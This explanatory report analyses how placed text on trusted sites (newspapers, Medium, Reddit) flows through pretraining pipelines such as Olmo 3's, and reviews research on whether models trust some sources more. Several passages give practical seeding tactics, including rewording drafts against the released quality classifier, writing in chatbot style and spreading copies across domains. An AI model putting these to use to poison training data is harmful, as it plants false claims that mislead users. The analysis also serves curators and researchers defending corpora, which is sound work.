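# Publishing on High-Reputation Websites to Gain Weight in AI Training Data

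## How web pages become training text, and what borrowing a host's reputation means

A developer first trains a language model on a pretraining corpus, a collection of trillions of words taken mostly from the web, and the model learns to predict each next word from the words before it. The corpus is too large for its curators, the people who assemble it, to read in full, so they use automatic rules and small scoring models to decide which pages to include and which the model sees more than once. Someone who wants to influence what models say therefore has a reason to publish on a site that developers already trust, such as a newspaper's site, Medium, LinkedIn or Reddit, instead of on their own site.

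Suppose a company sells magnesium capsules and wants people to believe that they cure insomnia. It pays a regional newspaper to publish an article saying so in a "wellness" folder of the newspaper's site. The newspaper is the host, a site that publishes other people's text as well as its own. The article is third-party content because nobody on the newspaper's staff wrote it. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) also counts work by freelancers and the site's own users as third-party content. Most third-party content is innocent, such as guest columns and news agency reports. The magnesium article is placed text, which means third-party content that someone puts on a host mainly to benefit from the host's reputation, with a search engine or an AI model as the intended reader. The company is a seeder if it hopes to influence a future model.

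The technique comes from search marketing, where it is called parasite SEO (SEO is search engine optimisation, or getting pages to rank higher in search results). Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its content and links, so that readers and ranking systems take the lender's page for the site's own. Google has had a policy against this since March 2024, and its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) changed how Google enforces it in Europe.

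Sellers have the most obvious motive. Political actors have a different one. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) compares seeding to a propaganda campaign that reaches crawlers first and aims to make a model repeat certain claims or narratives to its users. Some people also write for the models, hoping to shape how future AI systems see themselves.

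### One article's way into a corpus

Commercial developers keep most of their methods private, so the clearest view comes from an open project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each step for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and the team also released the training data. Other teams that start from the same raw material use similar methods, and *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of these pipelines as "largely homogeneous".

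The raw material is Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Its crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, visits the newspaper's site and saves the code of the pages it finds, perhaps including the magnesium article. But many sites turn crawlers away through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should not fetch, and a newspaper that does so keeps the placed article out of the archive along with its own reporting. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 of the archive's periodic snapshots, up to the end of 2024.

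Next, software extracts the main body of the page and discards menus, footers and similar elements. This removes much of what shows a human reader that the page belongs to a newspaper, but keeps the seller's prose. One reason to pay for an article is that a banner advertisement for the same capsules would not reach this stage. Scripts load such advertisements after the page itself has arrived, and Graf and colleagues found only empty slots for them in Common Crawl's copies.

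Next, the Olmo 3 pipeline applies crude rules. It drops pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols, a lot of internal repetition or common spam phrases. It also uses a language detector to keep only English pages. A competently written article on a newspaper's site should pass all of these filters, whereas a supplement shop's own domain could conceivably be on a blocklist. The rules apply to whole documents, so if the seller had left its claim as a reader's comment under a reporter's article, they would have kept or dropped the comment along with the article.

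The pipeline removes duplicates in three passes. The first deletes exact copies. The second finds nearly identical documents, such as one text on several domains with different headers, and keeps the copy the crawler saved most recently. The third finds passages of 500 bytes or more (about 80 English words) that occur repeatedly in the corpus and cuts the repeats, leaving at least one copy. The seller therefore gains little by running one article on forty newspaper sites, because the pipeline keeps roughly one copy and chooses among near-copies by crawl date, not by the host's reputation. Forty properly rewritten versions would probably count as forty documents. Ettinger and colleagues knew of earlier work in which frequently copied text tended to be of higher quality, but they deliberately gave up that signal so that they could control repetition themselves at a later step.

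The number of web documents falls like this:

| Step in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Collection from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Quality selection and mixing | 3.15 billion |

The overall survival rate of one document in eighty is a poor guide to the magnesium article's inclusion probability, the chance that a given piece of placed text ends up in the final corpus. The starting count includes a page again each time the crawler saved it, and the language filter accounts for part of the first big drop. The *CuraWeb* (2026) pipeline deleted exact copies before applying its blocklist. That deletion alone cut 184.9 billion English documents to 41.4 billion, and the blocklist then removed only about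 one in twenty of the remainder. An English article that has passed Olmo 3's duplicate removal has, on average, about a one-in-three chance of reaching the final mix, but that chance depends heavily on the next step.

That step is quality scoring, in which a small model called a quality classifier scores each document by its resemblance to examples the curators regard as good. For Olmo 3, the good examples were mostly conversations with chatbots, plus plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum, and the bad examples were a 30-gigabyte sample of web text. Such a score measures how a document is written, so a clear, friendly explanation of how magnesium ends insomnia could score well whether or not the claim is true. Some developers also try to assess accuracy. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a commercial pipeline in which larger language models rate every document on factual accuracy,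 coherence, information density and several other measures, though a rating model can only catch the errors it recognises.

A second classifier sorts the Olmo 3 documents into 24 topics. Within each topic the curators rank documents by quality score and divide them into twenty equal bands, and they decide how much text each topic should supply. To find good proportions they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them all, and fitted a formula that predicts how any mixture will perform. The winning mixture gave far more room to science, technology and software than those subjects have on the web. (A seller who writes up magnesium as popular science might gain from that.)

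Upsampling means showing a model some text more often than it occurs in the collected data, and downweighting means showing it less often. Let $u(q)$ be the number of copies made of a document whose quality score is at percentile $q$ of its topic. A plain filter sets $u$ to 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. Ettinger and colleagues got better models from a rising curve, and in the example they give, $u$ is 0 for the bottom 40 per cent and 7 for the top 5 per cent. They capped $u$ at 7 after experiments. The average of $u$, $\int_0^1 u(q)\,dq$, determines how much text the topic contributes, so an average of 2 doubles it.

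On that curve, the magnesium article could appear in the training mix seven times or not at all, depending on its score. Its training weight is the number of copies multiplied by its length, which is tiny in absolute terms. If the article is 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments developers use to measure text), seven copies make 7,000 tokens in a mix of 5.93 trillion, or about one token in 850 million.

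During training, the model goes through the mix about once, and each passage changes its internal numbers slightly. Olmo 3 then went through midtraining, a short stage on a smaller, more selective set of 100 billion tokens. Web pages from a high-quality subset of Common Crawl made up 22.5 per cent of that set. A page that scored well the first time therefore has some chance of appearing again in midtraining, where a single copy makes up about sixty times as large a share of the text as it did in the first mix.

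### Search rank and training weight

The newspaper placement can get the company two things. One is a higher position for the article in search results for a query like "magnesium for sleep". Google generally presumes that a page matches the overall quality of the other pages on its domain, and that presumption is a large part of what the company is paying for. Anyone can check the article's position for free by typing the query and can compare it with a competitor's, and the company can stop paying if the page sinks.

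Publishers also seek weight in training data, for which no public ranking exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, cleaned by methods including deduplication and classification. Anthropic's training-data summary for Claude Opus 5 (2026) states that crawling ran from March 2024 to July 2026 and may have taken in "most forms of publicly available online data". A seller cannot learn from either document whether its article was included, or how many times. An open corpus is easier to check, since anyone can search the released Olmo 3 data for a sentence, but only after the curators have finished their work. The finished model's answers are weak evidence too. If it recommends magnesium for insomnia, the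 cause may be the placed article or any of the many other pages that recommend it.

The effect is also slow to arrive. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5* gives that model a training cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the same cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so an article from February 2026 missed all three. Among the Fable models, it could first have mattered in the next version, for which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a June cutoff and a release on 1 September, about seven months after the article was published. Once it arrives, though, the effect lasts, because a newspaper can delete an article without changing what a model has already absorbed from it, and models stay in use for some time. Anthropic does not plan to retire Fable 5 before June 2027.

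### Training on a page and looking it up

Chatbots also fetch web pages while they answer. Their developers run separate robots for this and for collecting training data. Anthropic uses ClaudeBot to collect pages for training, Claude-SearchBot to improve search results and Claude-User to open pages at a user's request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides the work the same way among GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. A site can admit one robot and refuse another, though OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search if the site allows both.

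If a chatbot looks up the magnesium article, the model has the text only for that conversation. It can cite the newspaper, and the user can follow the link and notice that the piece has no reporter's name on it. The article's influence begins when the page goes up and ends when it comes down. If the model instead learned from the article in training, it usually has no record of where a claim about magnesium came from. A site that starts blocking ClaudeBot today signals only that Anthropic should leave its future material out of training. Search marketing carries over fairly directly to lookup, because some kind of search engine chooses the pages. Training is the harder case and the subject here, so lookup matters only where the same placed text serves both purposes.

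### The curator's choice

The newspaper's site holds decades of reporting that a model should learn from and a wellness folder that it should not. A curator who blocks the site loses the reporting, and one who admits all of it also lets in the folder. The remaining option is to split the host into partitions and give some of them less weight. A partition is any part that a curator can treat separately, such as a folder, a group of authors, the comment area or, on Reddit, a single forum or the posts with few votes. Can curators reduce the weight of some partitions and keep the value of the rest?

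Search engines such as Google already try something similar. Google looks for sections of a site that differ starkly from its main content and ranks them as if they were separate sites. But Google can also have a human reviewer inspect a suspicious folder, with the page's design, byline and links to the front page in view, and the site's owner can appeal. A curator of training data works on billions of documents after the extractor has discarded most of those clues. Sometimes there is no web page to inspect, because the text came in a licensed feed, which is data that a platform delivers to a developer under contract. The curator may also have no way to treat a folder differently. In the main Olmo 3 web pool, once a page is past the blocklist, the number of copies it receives depends on its topic and quality score, not on the site it came from.

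## How a host's reputation becomes weight in a corpus

The newspaper's name does matter earlier in the process, when a crawler sets how many of its pages to fetch and when curators decide which sites to exclude or include in full. It can also matter indirectly, because curators have often used text from reputable sources as examples of good writing to train quality classifiers.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the judgement concerns |
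|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Links between domains | A limit on pages to fetch from each domain | The host |
| Blocklists | The page's address | The page stays or goes | Mostly the host |
| Allowlists | A curator's choice of sources | A share of the corpus for each source | The host |
| Quality classifier | The document's words | A score | The document |
| Mixing of web pages | The document's topic and score | A number of copies | The document |

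### Crawling

Common Crawl knows of far more pages than it can fetch. Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, a set of slides by the archive's crawl engineer, puts an average monthly crawl at 3 billion pages, which link to more than 25 billion different addresses. Since 2017 the crawler has chosen among them mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a domain lies to all the others in the web's network of links. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula:

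$$H(v)=\sum_{u\neq v}\frac{1}{d(v,u)}$$

Here $v$ is the domain to be ranked, $u$ runs over every other domain, and $d(v,u)$ is the number of links in the shortest chain between them. A domain that links straight to $v$ adds 1 to its score, a domain two links away adds a half, and so on. PageRank, on which Google built its search engine, gives more weight to links from important domains. Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality because spammers can inflate PageRank more easily by building many pages that link to one another.

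Harmonic centrality still makes one well-placed link valuable. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 20,000 domains link straight to the newspaper and another 10 million lie two links away. Leaving out anything more distant, the newspaper's score is 20,000 plus 5 million, or 5.02 million. Suppose also that the magnesium company's shop has a single incoming link, from the article it paid for. The newspaper adds 1 to the shop's score, the 20,000 domains are now two links away and add 10,000, and the 10 million are three links away and add 3.33 million. The shop's score is therefore about two-thirds of the newspaper's. Its rank may still be far lower if many domains have similar scores, and the link may have no effect if the newspaper marks it "nofollow", an attribute that Nagel lists among those the crawler respects. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI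 Ranking*, a post on Common Crawl's blog, describes a free tool for checking a domain's rank and suggests that one link from a central site could do more than dozens from isolated ones.

The crawler uses a domain's rank to limit how many addresses it takes from that domain. In 2022, according to Nagel, the top domains could supply up to 35 million addresses per crawl, with at most 150,000 from any one subdomain. Domains ranked below 64 million, and domains the crawler had not seen before, could supply at most 1,000. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), which draws on interviews with Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer, reports that there is no fixed minimum score, because the cut-off moves with a monthly quota. The crawler calculates scores only for domains, and each page inherits its domain's score. A paid article in the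 wellness folder therefore starts with the same domain score as the newspaper's best investigation.

But a bigger crawl budget does not always give each page a better chance of being crawled. The crawler waits at least five seconds between requests to the same subdomain, and a crawl takes about 14 days, so it can request at most about 240,000 pages from each subdomain. If the newspaper has 1.5 million pages on a single subdomain, the crawler can fetch only a tenth of them under the limit of 150,000. A shop with forty pages is well within its limit of 1,000, if the crawler finds it at all. Being new helps the paid article, since Baack reports that the crawler prioritizes new addresses and those it has not visited for a while.

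Common Crawl warns in its statistics for December 2025 that highly ranked domains "tend to be underrepresented". CBS News supplied about 151,000 pages to that crawl. Blogspot supplied 19.4 million, but they were spread over 244,000 blogs, and Substack's 266,000 pages came to about six for each newsletter address. A new blog on such a platform gets the domain's rank on the first day but shares its crawl budget with every other blog there. Reddit, Medium and LinkedIn each supplied fewer than 100,000 of the crawl's 2.2 billion or so pages. Some hosts block the crawler entirely. Baack mentions the New York Times and Facebook, and says Facebook had been blocking it for much longer. Facebook is among the highest-ranked domains in Common Crawl's link data, but a high rank doesn't get pages into the crawl without the host's consent.

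Common Crawl visits central sites more often, so they appear in more of its monthly archives. Burns sets out an argument, popular with marketers, that these sites therefore make up more of the training data. Whether they do depends on how the curator removes duplicates. Olmo 3's pipeline removes them across all its snapshots, so ten captures of an unchanged article give it ten chances of getting in but no more weight than one capture would. A pipeline that removed duplicates only within each snapshot would preserve the advantage.

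### Blocklists and allowlists

Common Crawl does not judge what pages say, but it does use a domain's reputation to detect spam. In October 2017 its crawler fetched 56 million pages from a cluster of spam sites, about 1.5 per cent of that crawl. Common Crawl identified 300,000 spam domains from its link data and announced that it would start to penalise their pages. Spam clusters change quickly and offer almost no training examples, so the engineers look for imbalances, such as a poorly ranked domain with a huge number of subdomains. One of Nagel's indicators multiplies a domain's rank by its number of subdomains, so having many subdomains raises more suspicion about an obscure domain than a famous one. In 2021 the top suspect was 6suqmv2.site, which ranked about 34 millionth and had nearly a million subdomains. Blogspot had more than five million, but it ranked 24th, so its product was some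 270,000 times smaller.

Curators then apply blocklists of their own, as the Olmo 3 team did. They filter pages by address before any software has judged the writing, so the newspaper's name protects everything it publishes, including sponsored articles. If the magnesium company's shop once shared a domain with a spammer, this step might remove all its pages, however well written they are.

An allowlist does the opposite and admits a source because of what it is. Baack found that since 2020 most developers have combined broad web crawls with smaller sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia, arXiv (a repository of scientific papers) and collections of books. Ettinger and colleagues also did this for Olmo 3, using a crawler that started from academic sites and paper repositories. The PDF documents it collected make up 13.6 per cent of the model's pretraining mix. These documents also had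 to pass checks, one of which removed any document with more than 0.4 per cent of its words on a list of spam and search-marketing terms.

Being on an allowlist does not guarantee repetition. Olmo 3's mix contains arXiv's text about 2.4 times over, but only 2.5 billion of the 3.7 billion available tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. An allowlist can also cover only part of a host. For midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues selected Reddit's academically relevant forums and had a language model turn posts and comments from them into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9 per cent of that stage. A seeder can publish on an allowlisted source only if the source accepts work from outsiders, and the paper repositories are an obvious place to try.

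Whether allowlists improve models depends on how good the rest of the data is. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DCLM, a large public testbed for comparing ways to select training text. In one experiment, the team replaced a third of a web corpus with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), arXiv and code from GitHub. They scored the resulting models on CORE, an average over 22 tasks in which random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. With C4, an older and loosely filtered web corpus, the replacement raised the score from 23.7 to 25.9. With the team's own strictly filtered corpus, it lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9. The models were small and the team did little to measure variation between runs, so a gap of about one point is weak evidence. Still, the results suggest that a trusted name adds less once curators have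 a good way to judge each document.

### Quality classifiers

Curators train a quality classifier to tell their good, or positive, examples from negative ones, which are usually ordinary web text. Most open pipelines use fastText, a program that is fast enough for billions of pages because it does very little with each one. Its scoring rule for two classes comes down to this:

$$s=\sigma\left(b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{g_i}\right)$$

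The $g_i$ are the $n$ words and pairs of neighbouring words in the document. Each has a weight $w$, which training raises if the word or pair is more typical of the positive examples and lowers if it is more typical of the negative ones. The constant $b$ sets the starting point, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The score therefore depends on an average over the document's words and word pairs, and the formula does not include the newspaper's name.

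The host's reputation can still affect a classifier's scores through the choice of positive examples. OpenAI's positive examples for GPT-3 (2020) were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to, all reputable in some way. A classifier trained on them gives high scores to text that reads like an encyclopedia or a published book, wherever that text appears.

Li and colleagues tested whether such sources make the best examples. They trained fastText classifiers on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half negative. The negative examples were drawn at random from a cleaned web corpus. The positive examples were GPT-3-style references for some classifiers, and for one they were a mixture of chatbot instructions with their answers and high-scoring posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. For each classifier, they kept the top 10 per cent of web documents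 and trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on them.

| Positive examples | Share kept | CORE score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot instructions and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia alone | 10% | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit alone | 10% | 34.7 |
| Chatbot instructions and Explain Like I'm Five | 15% | 39.8 |
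| Chatbot instructions and Explain Like I'm Five | 20% | 38.7 |

Filtering for helpful explanation did better than filtering for prestige by 3.5 points, and the stricter threshold worked better. In a smaller test, keeping the pages with the highest PageRank did worse than using no quality filter at all. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for picking good training text, so the word "quality" should be read with caution here. It means that a document helps a model do well on tests.

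For FineWeb-Edu, another widely used corpus, a large language model rated a sample of web pages for educational value, and a small classifier trained on those ratings scored the rest. Li and colleagues found that 7-billion-parameter models trained on 280 billion tokens scored 48.9 on CORE with their own selection of pages and 41.9 with FineWeb-Edu. The magnesium article would probably fare much the same under either approach, and neither involves checking who paid for it.

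Scoring by resemblance has a well-known weakness, and Baack repeats an earlier warning that aggressive filtering selects documents with "features superficially resembling the high quality data". Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) call classifier filtering the dominant method in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*. When they filtered Common Crawl text with the DCLM classifier, too little programming material survived, and the resulting models were worse at code than models trained on a deliberately varied selection. A good programming blog can lose pages at this step because they don't sound like the examples, even if programmers respect the blog.

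A seeder can exploit the same weakness from any site. Ettinger and colleagues released the Olmo 3 classifier, so anyone can score a draft, reword it and score it again. And since many of the positive examples for the Olmo 3 and DCLM classifiers are chatbot conversations, an article written by a chatbot may already be close to the target style.

### Mixing

The upsampling curve described earlier, which drops the bottom 40 per cent of documents, is only one example, because each of Olmo 3's topics has its own. Three things fix the curve for a topic: the share of the corpus that the topic should fill, the total length of training, and the cap of seven copies. The first two set the average number of copies. The curators then look for a rising curve $u(q)$ with that average and read off a rate for each of the twenty quality bands:

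$$r_i=\frac{1}{0.05}\int_{0.05(i-1)}^{0.05i}u(q)\,dq$$

Two documents with identical scores can get different numbers of copies because one is about software and the other about fashion. The percentiles also compare documents within a topic, so a decent article ranks higher when the others are poor. A seeder whose subject attracts mostly bad writing therefore has an easier task than one who competes with university lecturers.

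Repetition also makes small differences in score matter more. Under a plain filter, a document only has to clear the threshold, so a page at the 96th percentile gets the same single copy as a page at the 91st. Under a rising curve, the higher-scoring page may get several times as many copies as the other. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adopts Olmo 3's scheme of twenty bands and notes that classifiers must therefore rank documents reliably over the whole range of scores. It compares several classifiers by the computing power that models needed after training on each selection, with the DCLM classifier as the baseline. Better ranking should help with honest text, but it will not necessarily hurt a seeder, because an article written to resemble the best documents will move up along with them.

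At this step, curators assign a share based on origin only to sources they handle separately, such as Wikipedia and the academic PDFs.

### Expected appearances

The steps combine into a simple estimate of how often a model will see a given text during pretraining:

$$E=P(\text{crawled})\times P(\text{kept})\times \text{number of repeats}$$

$P(\text{kept})$ is the chance that a text the crawler has saved passes the blocklists, the other rules and the quality threshold. The number of repeats is the average for texts that pass. No one has published these figures for single pages, so the inputs below are illustrative guesses. They describe the magnesium article on the company's new site and on the newspaper's site, first as ordinary marketing and then rewritten in the style of the classifier's positive examples. For the company's site, $P(\text{kept})$ includes a one-in-ten chance that the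 domain is on a blocklist.

| Case (illustrative) | P(crawled) | P(kept) | Repeats | Expected appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown site, ordinary text | 0.3 | 0.54 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Trusted host, ordinary text | 0.8 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Unknown site, rewritten text | 0.3 | 0.81 | 5 | 1.22 |
| Trusted host, rewritten text | 0.8 | 0.90 | 5 | 3.60 |
| Trusted host that blocks the crawler | 0 | – | – | 0 |

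With these inputs, publishing in the newspaper multiplies the expected appearances by about three, and rewriting the article multiplies them by nearly four. The company would therefore gain more from rewriting the article for its own site than from paying the newspaper to run the original, though doing both is best. The newspaper helps only with the crawl and the blocklist, because the number of repeats depends on the text.

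The comparison depends heavily on the guess about how likely the crawler is to save the article from the unknown site. If that chance were only 5 per cent, the newspaper's advantage would rise from three times to about eighteen, and the host would matter far more than the style. New domains with few incoming links may well be in that position. The company can cheaply improve its odds by posting the same text on five unknown sites. If each has an independent chance of 0.3, the chance that the crawler saves at least one copy is $1-0.7^5$, or 0.83, slightly better than the newspaper's 0.8. The removal of duplicates then leaves one copy, so the extra sites make it more likely that the text is included but add no weight of their own.

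### What the leading laboratories keep private

All of this describes open projects. Common Crawl estimates that its archive supplies 70 to 90 per cent of the training tokens for nearly all large language models, but it has an interest in a high figure. Baack notes that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. Companies that collect their own pages need not use harmonic centrality, and they do not disclose how they set each site's crawl budget.

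In 2024, Li and colleagues observed that details of training sets were becoming rarer, even for models whose weights anyone can download. That same year, Baack found that OpenAI and Meta had withheld information for "competitive reasons". Anthropic's 2026 documents list its cleaning methods but give no detail. Outsiders do not know which hosts the leading laboratories block or include in full, what examples they trained their classifiers on, how strict their thresholds are, or how many times they repeat the best documents.

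They also do not know whether the host affects a page's score at the scoring step. The data that Li and colleagues released stores each page's address next to its text, so a curator could easily add points for a trusted domain or subtract them for one folder within it. The open recipes do not use the address, and the leading laboratories have not disclosed whether they do.

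## Whether models learn to believe some hosts more than others

The open recipes train a model on a page's text without its address. The model can therefore connect the magnesium article with the newspaper only if the text reveals the source, through a byline, a phrase such as "told the Gazette" or a recognisable house style. The seller's article may have none of these.

If a site's name survives in the text, a model may learn to associate that name with credibility. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models which handle both images and text treat some news outlets as more credible than others, and that their ranking of eight outlets correlates with a professional rating service's. Whether a model is more likely to believe a claim because it appears with such a name is a separate question. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it answers related questions as though the claim were true.

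### Learning which label to rely on

Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first circulated in 2023) that training can lead a model to believe some sources more than others. They fine-tuned (further trained) Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a small dataset that gave famous people made-up aliases. Some documents defined an alias, for example by stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers that used only the alias ("What did xyz do?" "Queen"). Every definition began with one of two random six-character strings, which stood in for a source's name. Definitions that began with one string always matched the answers elsewhere in the data, and definitions that began with the other never did.

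The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions, and quizzed it about them. It did better on the aliases that the reliable string had introduced. The second stage didn't reward the model for preferring either string, so the first stage must have changed how it learned from later text. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, meaning that the model learned how to learn without anyone designing it to. The gap was small but held up over 20 repeats, and it widened when they asked the model directly who "xyz" was.

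In one variation, which resembles the newspaper's situation, the reliable string was wrong about some aliases and the unreliable string was right about the same share. When each was right half the time, the model ignored the strings. When the reliable string was right 95 per cent of the time, the model took up its false definitions more readily than the unreliable string's true ones, even though questions in the training data contradicted the false definitions. If web text worked the same way, a model would be more likely to believe a false article in a newspaper whose other articles were mostly accurate.

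The likely mechanism involves the direction in which each document pushes the model's parameters. Let $g_d$ be the push from a definition and $g_a$ the push from a matching question and answer. Their alignment is

$$\rho=\frac{g_d\cdot g_a}{\lVert g_d\rVert\,\lVert g_a\rVert}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found higher alignment for definitions under the reliable string, so learning one of those also moved the model towards the right answers. They regard this as part of the explanation at most.

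These results call for caution, partly because all the data was artificial. The effect grew with model size, from about a billion parameters upwards, which suggests that it could matter more in large models. But it weakened with larger batches (more examples per update), and commercial developers use very large ones. On the question of whether models believe reliable sources more, the model did better with a string it had never seen before than with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

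*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used a much bigger model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and sources with ordinary names. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and fine-tuned the model on descriptions of what each does. "TechNews" and "BusinessNews" gave conflicting descriptions of every chatbot. For 40 of them, the data also included unattributed descriptions that matched one source or the other, and the share matching TechNews counted as TechNews's reliability. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

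| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews (mean of five runs) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

When sources disagreed in a test by Berglund and colleagues, the model sided more than 90% of the time with a source that had been right 75% of the time. It did not split its answers in proportion to each source's record, which is good news for anyone publishing on a host whose record is only decent. However, the test only required the model to recall a description. Early results were inconclusive when the researchers asked it to act on the better source's description.

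In both experiments, a source gained credibility by agreeing with the rest of the data, not by being famous. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains both results as the model inferring a hidden fact, the source's reliability, from how well the source's statements fit everything else. A newspaper provides much weaker evidence of this kind than TechNews did, because its name may appear in only some of its articles and few of its claims have a matching unattributed statement nearby to confirm them.

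### A test on a larger scale

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They implanted false claims by fine-tuning it on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One version of the documents credited the claims to real, well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody in particular. The model believed the claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced belief on some tests, but also made the documents more generic. Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly.

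This result does not refute the earlier ones, because within each version every synthetic document supported the false claim and had the same sort of source, so the model never saw good and bad sources disagree. Still, the setting is closer to the seller's than random strings are. Llama had already trained on a great deal of web text, from which it could have learned which institutions are reliable, yet a famous name in the document made no measurable difference. To settle the matter, someone would need to vary the source cues in a real web corpus and train a model on it from the start, which none of these three teams did.

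Agreement between claims may also partly substitute for a host's reputation. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, without sources. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct version 59 per cent of the time. Models with 26 million or fewer did no better than chance. The paper raises the possibility that mutually consistent errors could defeat this preference. Marketing claims are often consistent with one another because sellers copy from the same few sources.

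### Reading a doubtful source

A model that learned in training to weigh sources should also be able to do so when given documents with labeled sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models can in *The SMeL Test* (SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy). They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the styles of the Encyclopedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site and an unattributed rant. Each document carried a matching web address or was marked as having an unknown source. The tested models received these documents among irrelevant web pages and were told to disregard anything untrustworthy.

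In the simplest task, the only document with the answer came from a bad source, so the model should have declined to answer. GPT-4o repeated 4chan's figure 99.5 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, did so 99.2 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, repeating it 37.3 per cent of the time.

The other tasks paired a reliable document with a weak one. The table shows how often models failed when the reliable document was in Britannica's style. In the question task, models failed if they gave any response other than the reliable document's answer. In the summary task, they failed if their summary contained anything from the weak document.

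| Task | Weak source | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question on which the documents disagree | Reddit | 27.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| Answer a question on which the documents disagree | 4chan | 10.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Summarise the topic from both documents | Reddit | 60.2% | 57.3% | 60.8% |
| Summarise the topic from both documents | 4chan | 19.7% | 6.7% | 40.7% |

Models do tell sources apart, and every model tested treated Reddit as more reliable than the other weak sources. They were good at resolving direct contradictions, especially the reasoning models, but bad at leaving out claims that only the weak document made. Most placed text resembles the second case. The magnesium article, for example, adds a claim that no news report contradicts.

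Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real articles, one from Reuters and one from an outlet that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable, and inserted a small contradiction into each pair. GPT-4o's failure rate was 28.8 per cent, against 20.3 per cent on the synthetic documents, and Gemini's was 24.0 per cent against 9.3. The rates were probably higher because both articles in each pair were written as news, so their style gave fewer clues about which source was reliable. Sponsored articles in newspapers imitate news so that their style gives readers fewer such clues.

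The models could rank the sources correctly when asked, but often failed to act on the ranking. Gemini, for example, said a Reuters report of the colour of Colin Powell's shirt was more trustworthy than another report, but declined to choose between them.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in 13 models over nearly 670,000 trials. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news site gave some figure, often a wrong one, and asked again. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the model's answers before and after, its source discernment is

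$$\rho\left(\lvert P_1-P_2\rvert,\,R\right)$$

the rank correlation between how far the answer moved and the site's reliability rating $R$. A model that moved further for better sources would score well above 0, up to a maximum of 1. The 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. GPT-5 kept its correct answers under pressure far more often than the much older GPT-3.5, but its source discernment was hardly better (0.032 against 0.026). The site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both were tiny. Instructing a model to rate the source first raised its score to 0.089.

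Source names may still have an effect despite these results. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 13 open models had to choose between two equally plausible invented facts, and they consistently preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media. Repeating the weaker source's claim could reverse the preference. A source's name seems to help a model choose between equally plausible claims, but to have little influence on whether it changes or keeps an existing answer. In an extreme case from *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards advice on multiple-choice questions even when the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as 0 per cent.

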